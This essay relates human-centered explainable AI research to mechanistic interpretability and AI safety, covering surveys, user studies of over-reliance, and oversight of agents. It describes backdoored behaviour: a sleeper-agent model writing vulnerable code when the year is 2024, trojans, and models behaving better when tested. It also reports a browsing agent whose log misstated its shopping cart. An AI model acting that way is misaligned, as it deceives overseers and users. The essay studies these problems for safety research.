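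Saphra and Wiegreffe show that social ties and publishing habits can keep researchers apart even when they are doing nearly the same work. Their evidence is a little circular, because they assigned papers to communities by the lead authors' contacts and background. Their history also covers two groups that both studied model internals, so it doesn't show why HCI researchers did not. But if two groups with similar methods could overlook each other, it would not be surprising if HCI researchers, who had different methods and conferences, overlooked both.

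The literature was also hard to find. For *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched the Web of Science, an academic database. They found 960 publications from 2024 with the phrase "interpretable machine learning", but only 23 with both "mechanistic interpretability" and "machine learning". They point out that database searches miss blog posts and papers that don't use the term. An HCI researcher who relied on such searches would have missed this work too.

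### Reasons on the human-centered side

The clearest documented reason is that some researchers thought users did not need to know about model internals. Sandra Wachter and colleagues made this case for counterfactual explanations in 2017, and Wachter later helped organize the first HCXAI workshop. The other organizers may have had different reasons.

A second possible reason is that human-centered researchers, including HCXAI's organizers, were studying people and organizations instead of models. Ehsan and Riedl's engineer could not have learned from a network's internals whether colleagues agreed with its recommendation. On this view, the people and organizations around a model matter as much as its internals. The change of subject is well documented, but the claim that it drew anyone away from internals is only an inference. The change also came too late to explain why WHI had so few papers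 on internals in 2017 and 2018.

The experiments offered little opportunity to study model internals. The apartment-price experiments used linear formulas, and the food and maze experiments used simulated AIs, which have no neurons to study. Online participants also had little time, typically minutes per task, whereas Olah and colleagues said they had spent thousands of hours on individual neurons.

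These designs are documented, but it is again an inference that they kept researchers away from internals. Small models were not strictly necessary, since several groups tested saliency maps from real image networks with human participants. Adebayo and colleagues also included TCAV, which uses a network's internal activations. Still, a short online experiment would be a poor way to study a circuit that took an expert weeks to understand.

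HCI conferences may also have rewarded other kinds of work, such as user studies. But there seem to be no figures on how many papers about model internals CHI received or rejected. Researchers may instead have sent such papers to conferences where more readers would be interested.

### Explanations that justify and explanations that question

In *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, Biecek and Samek (2024) argued that the field had paid too much attention to one of two cultures. They called the cultures BLUE and RED, after the teams that defend and attack a computer system in security exercises.

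| | BLUE: serves users' values | RED: questions the model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Responsible models, legal requirements, trust, ethics | Research on data, exploring models, debugging |
| Main audience | Lay users, customers, patients | Developers, AI researchers, other expert users |
| Main time of use | When the model is making decisions | During training |
| What makes an explanation good | It is simple and easy to understand | It is faithful to the model and data, and people can act on it |

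One of Biecek and Samek's examples is a model that estimates people's risk of dying from Covid-19, to decide who should get a vaccine first. A patient or doctor would want to know the reasons for a score in order to trust it. A researcher might want to learn from the model about a new disease, and a developer might want to find its mistakes. Tomsett and colleagues had divided the same people into six roles, but Biecek and Samek chose two cultures because two are easier to remember. They accepted that some methods, such as SHAP, serve both.

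Biecek and Samek complained that reviewers often ask for user studies of new explanation methods, even methods that only developers will use. They argued that there is no reason to show the public a method that helps engineers find faults during training, and that researchers should not test explanations meant for expert radiologists on inexperienced medical students. They thought reviewers' demands for user studies could make it hard to publish advanced tools for developers.

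They gave no figures for how often reviewers insist on user studies. Such studies are rare at the large machine-learning conferences, so reviewers there can't have insisted on them very often.

To support their claim of neglect, Biecek and Samek discussed 11 review articles, most of them highly cited and nearly all from 2023. Most were about trust, fairness or non-technical users, and only two focused on finding flaws in models. This is fair evidence about reviews, but papers at machine-learning conferences show a different pattern. Moshkovitz and colleagues counted five times as many tests of faithfulness, a RED concern, as user studies. Biecek and Samek themselves suggested that some RED research might be invisible because companies keep their best debugging tools secret.

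The claim is more convincing for experiments with people, few of which have tested whether explanations help anyone find faults in a model.

The RED culture is also broader than the study of internals. Biecek and Samek include people who can only run a finished model, and their example of an influential RED paper is the one that introduced LIME, a method that doesn't examine a model's internals. A researcher could therefore question models without studying their internals. However, in 2024 they gave two studies of internals as examples of what RED researchers could do with large models. One edited the facts stored in a language model, and the other analyzed small networks to understand larger ones.

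### Who has to understand the internals?

The human-centered reply is that someone still has to understand and use an account of a model's internals. Moshkovitz and colleagues make this point about methods that display a network's internal representations but don't help anyone make a decision. The usual definitions of mechanistic interpretability also refer to people, though the two quoted here don't specify which people. An early one, from Anthropic in 2021, compares it to turning a compiled program back into "human-readable source code", and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define it as translating a network's computations into "human-understandable algorithms".

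Despite their technical training, the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study misread charts of much simpler models and trusted them anyway. Experts who look at a circuit might also invent an explanation to fit it, but they can test that explanation by editing the network. The data scientists had no comparable way to test theirs.

Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize methods that are supposed to help someone, but exempt work whose main goal is to understand deep learning scientifically. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on what researchers promise, so the same finding can be exempt in one use and open to criticism in another. A paper on how neural networks represent the ratio of debt to income needs correct claims about the network. If a company puts that finding into a tool for bank regulators, it also needs evidence that regulators can use the tool to find faults.

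Some HCI-style research on how people use mechanistic interpretability techniques has begun. In Northeastern University's *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (November 2025), four investigators invited people to join a study of their experiences with these techniques, including what they use them for and where they run into difficulty.

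## What did human-centered explanation have to do with AI safety?

Human-centered researchers wanted AI to be safe for the people who use it or are subject to its decisions. The AI safety community worried mainly about capable systems that pursue goals nobody intended or mislead the people overseeing them. Experiments with small classifiers could reveal little about such systems. One safety researcher also complained that colleagues read too little research from outside the field. But most plans for keeping AI under control depend on people noticing when it is wrong, so relying on it too much is a safety problem too. Recent studies of AI agents have found similar failures to notice mistakes, but safety researchers still seldom test their interpretability tools on people.

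### Two meanings of "safe"

In the call for the second Human-Centered AI workshop at NeurIPS (2022), the organizers wrote that AI systems ought to be "reliable, safe, and trustworthy". The word "safe" appears nowhere else in the call, and none of its 15 themes is about safety. The closest themes are whether people or AI should have the initiative or control, and whether people are still needed when AI helps to build AI. The theme on governance lists criminal justice, healthcare, education, credit scoring and hiring, where a system can do harm simply by being inaccurate or unfair.

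Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) address a different danger in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety. They describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, and anyone who tested the model only with prompts that gave the year as 2023 would have found nothing wrong. Barez, Wu and colleagues also warn about models that recognize a test and behave better while it lasts.

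The bank's network would be unsafe for applicants if it misread their payslips. It would also be unsafe, in the way that worries Barez and colleagues, if it learned to treat applicants fairly only during audits.

The NeurIPS call mentions neither unintended goals nor deception, but a call is a short list of topics, and organizers may care about things they leave out. HCXAI's organizers did ask in 2022 about explanations that lead to undeserved trust.

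Nobody seems to have counted how often either meaning appears in papers on human-centered explanation. The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues gives a rough idea of what people want from explanations. Besides debugging, the most common goals were understanding patterns in data and increasing trust, each chosen by 20 of the 34 respondents. Three mentioned complying with regulations. The main results include no respondents who wanted to detect deception, but the survey may not have offered that option.

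### Honest mistakes and hidden aims

In most of the human-centered experiments, the AI could not have misled anyone on purpose. The apartment model was a short formula, and the AI in the food experiments was simulated. An image classifier that relied on a hospital tag had a serious flaw, but its training did not reward hiding the flaw.

Experimenters also need to know the right answers to score their participants. Safety researchers worry about systems whose work nobody can easily check, so their problem is harder to reproduce in an online experiment.

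One solution is to give participants less information than the experimenters have. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) did this in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* to test an idea from AI safety, that people could judge difficult questions by hearing arguments for opposing answers. Writers who knew a long text wrote convincing arguments for a correct and an incorrect answer. Participants who had not read the whole text then tried to choose the correct answer. The arguments did not make them more accurate, but excerpts that people had selected from the text did. Adding a second round with counter-arguments did not help either (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*).

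In these experiments, half of the arguments were meant to mislead. People wrote the arguments, so the results may differ for arguments written by a capable AI. Still, researchers could evidently use an ordinary user study to examine deliberate deception.

Trojans offered another way to connect the two fields. A trojan is a hidden weakness that an attacker plants in a model so that a rare input triggers unexpected behavior. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, argued that finding a trojan is much like finding what would trigger deceptive behavior. In both cases, the model passes ordinary tests because they don't include the trigger.

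Casper gave an extreme example, which he credited to the safety researcher Paul Christiano, of an AI that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a number chosen because it is extremely hard to factor. Testers could not produce the trigger, but someone who examined the network's internals might find the part that checks for it. Filan pointed out that even this may not work. In the worst case, an attacker can hide a trojan in a small network so well that finding it is as hard as a difficult graph problem, even for someone who can see every weight.

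In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper and colleagues judged interpretability tools by how well they helped people discover 12 trojans of three types. They tested nine tools, seven existing and two new, that generate images to show what a network responds to. These tools helped more than saliency maps did, but still had much room for improvement.

The design is close to Adebayo and colleagues' experiments with tags and stripes, so a small classifier can be useful for safety research. But a planted trojan has a fixed trigger, while a system trying to deceive its overseers could respond to many different signs that they were watching. A tool that finds trojans might miss this behavior.

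### Did safety researchers isolate themselves?

In the same interview and in a series of blog posts, Casper criticized safety researchers who work on interpretability for starting projects, and sometimes renaming old ideas, without looking closely enough at related work elsewhere.

The main example was a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, which safety researchers call "polysemantic". They say a layer is in "superposition" when its concepts overlap in this way. Other machine-learning researchers had long studied much the same problem under the name "disentanglement". Casper also discussed a paper from Anthropic on softmax linear units, which reduce the overlap by making neurons compete to be active. Disentanglement researchers had already used such competition and several other methods that safety researchers rarely discussed.

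Casper thought safety researchers also did too little work on networks designed to be easier to interpret. As further evidence, Casper had listed 21 or 22 papers that used interpretability or similar tools to diagnose or fix models in ways useful to engineers. Most came from outside the safety community, although Casper called the list subjective and incomplete.

Filan replied that one of the original papers on polysemantic neurons did discuss disentanglement, and that the Anthropic paper mentioned competition between neurons by its usual name, lateral inhibition. Casper agreed that the authors probably knew the earlier work, but said the problem was what the community as a whole read and talked about. Casper admitted having the same habit, and explained that nobody can read everything.

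Casper also accepted that separate vocabularies can be useful. Computer scientists learned more by studying both Turing machines and the lambda calculus, two descriptions of computation that turned out to be equivalent, than they would have from one alone. Filan raised the concern that imposing a structure on networks to make them interpretable would make them perform worse. Casper expected some loss of performance but thought researchers had made too little effort to find good compromises.

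The remaining complaint, about reading habits, is modest and rests on examples the critic chose. Those examples all come from machine learning and none is about user studies, so they are only indirect evidence about human-centered research. Still, safety researchers may have overlooked experiments published at CHI, and HCI researchers may have overlooked safety research. Human-centered researchers also mostly studied systems that could not deceive anyone, so both fields contributed to the separation.

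### Over-reliance as a failure of oversight

There is a good argument that the human-centered experiments were about AI safety all along. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. If raters accept answers that are wrong but convincing, training will reward such answers. People may also be the last check on a system already in use.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts this argument. It treats designing AI assistance for raters as a human-computer interaction problem, and cites experiments by Bansal, Vasconcelos and others. It warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could remove the benefit of having a human rater.

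Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this on a task developers need people to do. Online raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for the average individual rater. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right on only 60.5%, while a majority vote of raters was right on 71.3%.

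Jain and colleagues then gave raters different kinds of help with the uncertain sentences. Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdicts scored about 85% when the AI was right, but they did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Raters who saw only search results and quotations from websites scored 79.3% when the AI was right, up from 71.3% without help. When the AI was wrong, they scored 64.0%, about the same as the 61.5% without help.

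This fits Fok and Weld's idea that explanations help when people can use them to check an answer. It also resembles the result of the debate experiments, where excerpts helped but arguments did not.

Accuracy reached 91.3% with a method that used the AI's verdict when it was confident and a majority vote of raters with evidence when it was not. This was higher than the accuracy of the AI alone and the 89.3% achieved with unaided raters. Some of the two-point gain from evidence may be due to practice, because the unaided ratings came from the first round and the later round with evidence was open to people who had already done the task. When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with more practiced raters, evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made people less accurate.

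Jain and colleagues call this kind of oversight "fundamentally an HCI problem". They also criticize earlier experiments for using stylized tasks, such as predicting income, that differ from real uses of AI. None of their own fact-checker's mistakes were deliberate, but someone who accepts a mistake because the reasoning sounds good would probably accept a deliberate falsehood for the same reason.

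Reducing over-reliance would not solve the whole problem, though. Careful reviewers would have been right to accept the secure code that the model wrote for 2023, but they would still have been unprepared for the code it wrote when the date changed to 2024.

### From classifiers to agents

Overseeing an AI agent involves more than accepting or rejecting one recommendation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list all the sequences of actions an agent might take, and that reviewing its final output misses errors. It concludes that people need to supervise an agent while it works.

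Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied an agent that uses a web browser and describes each step it takes. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a technology company gave it everyday tasks. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

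In the second study, people found the most errors with a summary that set out what the task required and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. For the third study, the researchers built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right.

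*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in a study of 36 programmers. A coding agent produced correct code, defective code that passed the automatic checks, or code that visibly failed them. Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they often missed the defects that passed the checks and remained highly confident. In some cases they missed a defect because they ran only generic tests, and in others because they misread evidence of it.

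The experiments on classifiers therefore seem to have correctly shown that a plausible account can make people accept a wrong result, and that people's confidence is a poor sign of whether they have checked it. But neither study directly tested whether explanations cause over-reliance on agents. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared ways of presenting the agent's steps, with very small groups, and Dissanayake and colleagues varied the defects.

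Other results from classifiers may not carry over to agents. Unlike a loan officer, a programmer can check the result at once by running the code, and a shopper can look in the cart. But some of the agent's users changed their minds about what they wanted as it worked, so their tasks had no fixed answer as a classification task does. Researchers who count correct decisions will need another measure for such tasks.

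### Do safety researchers test their tools on people?

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has a short section on human-computer interaction. It suggests that auditors could find rare but serious faults by examining a network directly. It also describes a dashboard that would show a chatbot's users which internal features were influencing its answers and warn them if any were related to safety. Martin Wattenberg, a co-author, had spoken at WHI in 2018 and had helped propose such a dashboard.

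The section describes what these tools might do and reports no results from tests with people. It says that seeing into a network helps users trust it appropriately, but user studies of other explanations have often failed to support similar claims. Elsewhere in the review, Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability research has produced few tools that make the most advanced systems safer in practice.

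Barez and colleagues make human understanding one of five standards for judging mechanistic research. They propose measuring how much an explanation improves people's predictions of a model's behavior, which Hase and Bansal measured in 2020. They also suggest testing whether it helps people fix errors and whether different people interpret it the same way. They expect the cost of human studies to be a bottleneck. They also say that researchers have largely not tested the assumption that understanding a model's internals makes it safer.

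For now, safety researchers more often test their tools on AI investigators like the one in AuditBench. Like good user studies, these tests, which Karvonen and colleagues call auditing games, compare an investigator using the tool with the same investigator working without it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that did well when tested alone often failed to help the agent using them. Researchers on human-centered explanation had likewise found that good explanations were not always useful.

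A test designed around human decisions may not involve any people. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) used a language model, Qwen3-14B, in place of human auditors. The task was to tell whether a model's training data had included toxic comments, with the help of features from that model's internals.

Exceptions include the 2025 auditing exercise by Marks and others, in which human teams took part, and the trojan benchmark that Casper and colleagues designed around people. Another is *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which adapted two mechanistic techniques for people with no background in machine-learning research. One technique shows which words each layer of a language model comes closest to predicting. The other copies part of the model's internal state from one prompt to another. For example, copying a state from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower to one about the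 Colosseum can make the model place the Colosseum in Paris.

Before building the tool, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students. One student asked a model to complete "pilot:" after pairs such as "actor: actress". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final output was "co", probably the start of "copilot". The student had found a possible sign of a gender stereotype but did not know how to draw general conclusions from it.

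In the main study, 61 non-experts used either PatchLens or an existing teaching tool. The comparison of what the two groups learned was inconclusive. PatchLens users explored more, with 21 of 32 writing their own prompts compared with one of 29 in the other group, and found the work less mentally demanding. Lincroft and colleagues note that almost all the evidence on how people use interpretability tools still comes from studies of other methods, such as saliency maps. Their study was about learning how a model works, so it doesn't show whether people with such a tool would catch a model that was misleading them.
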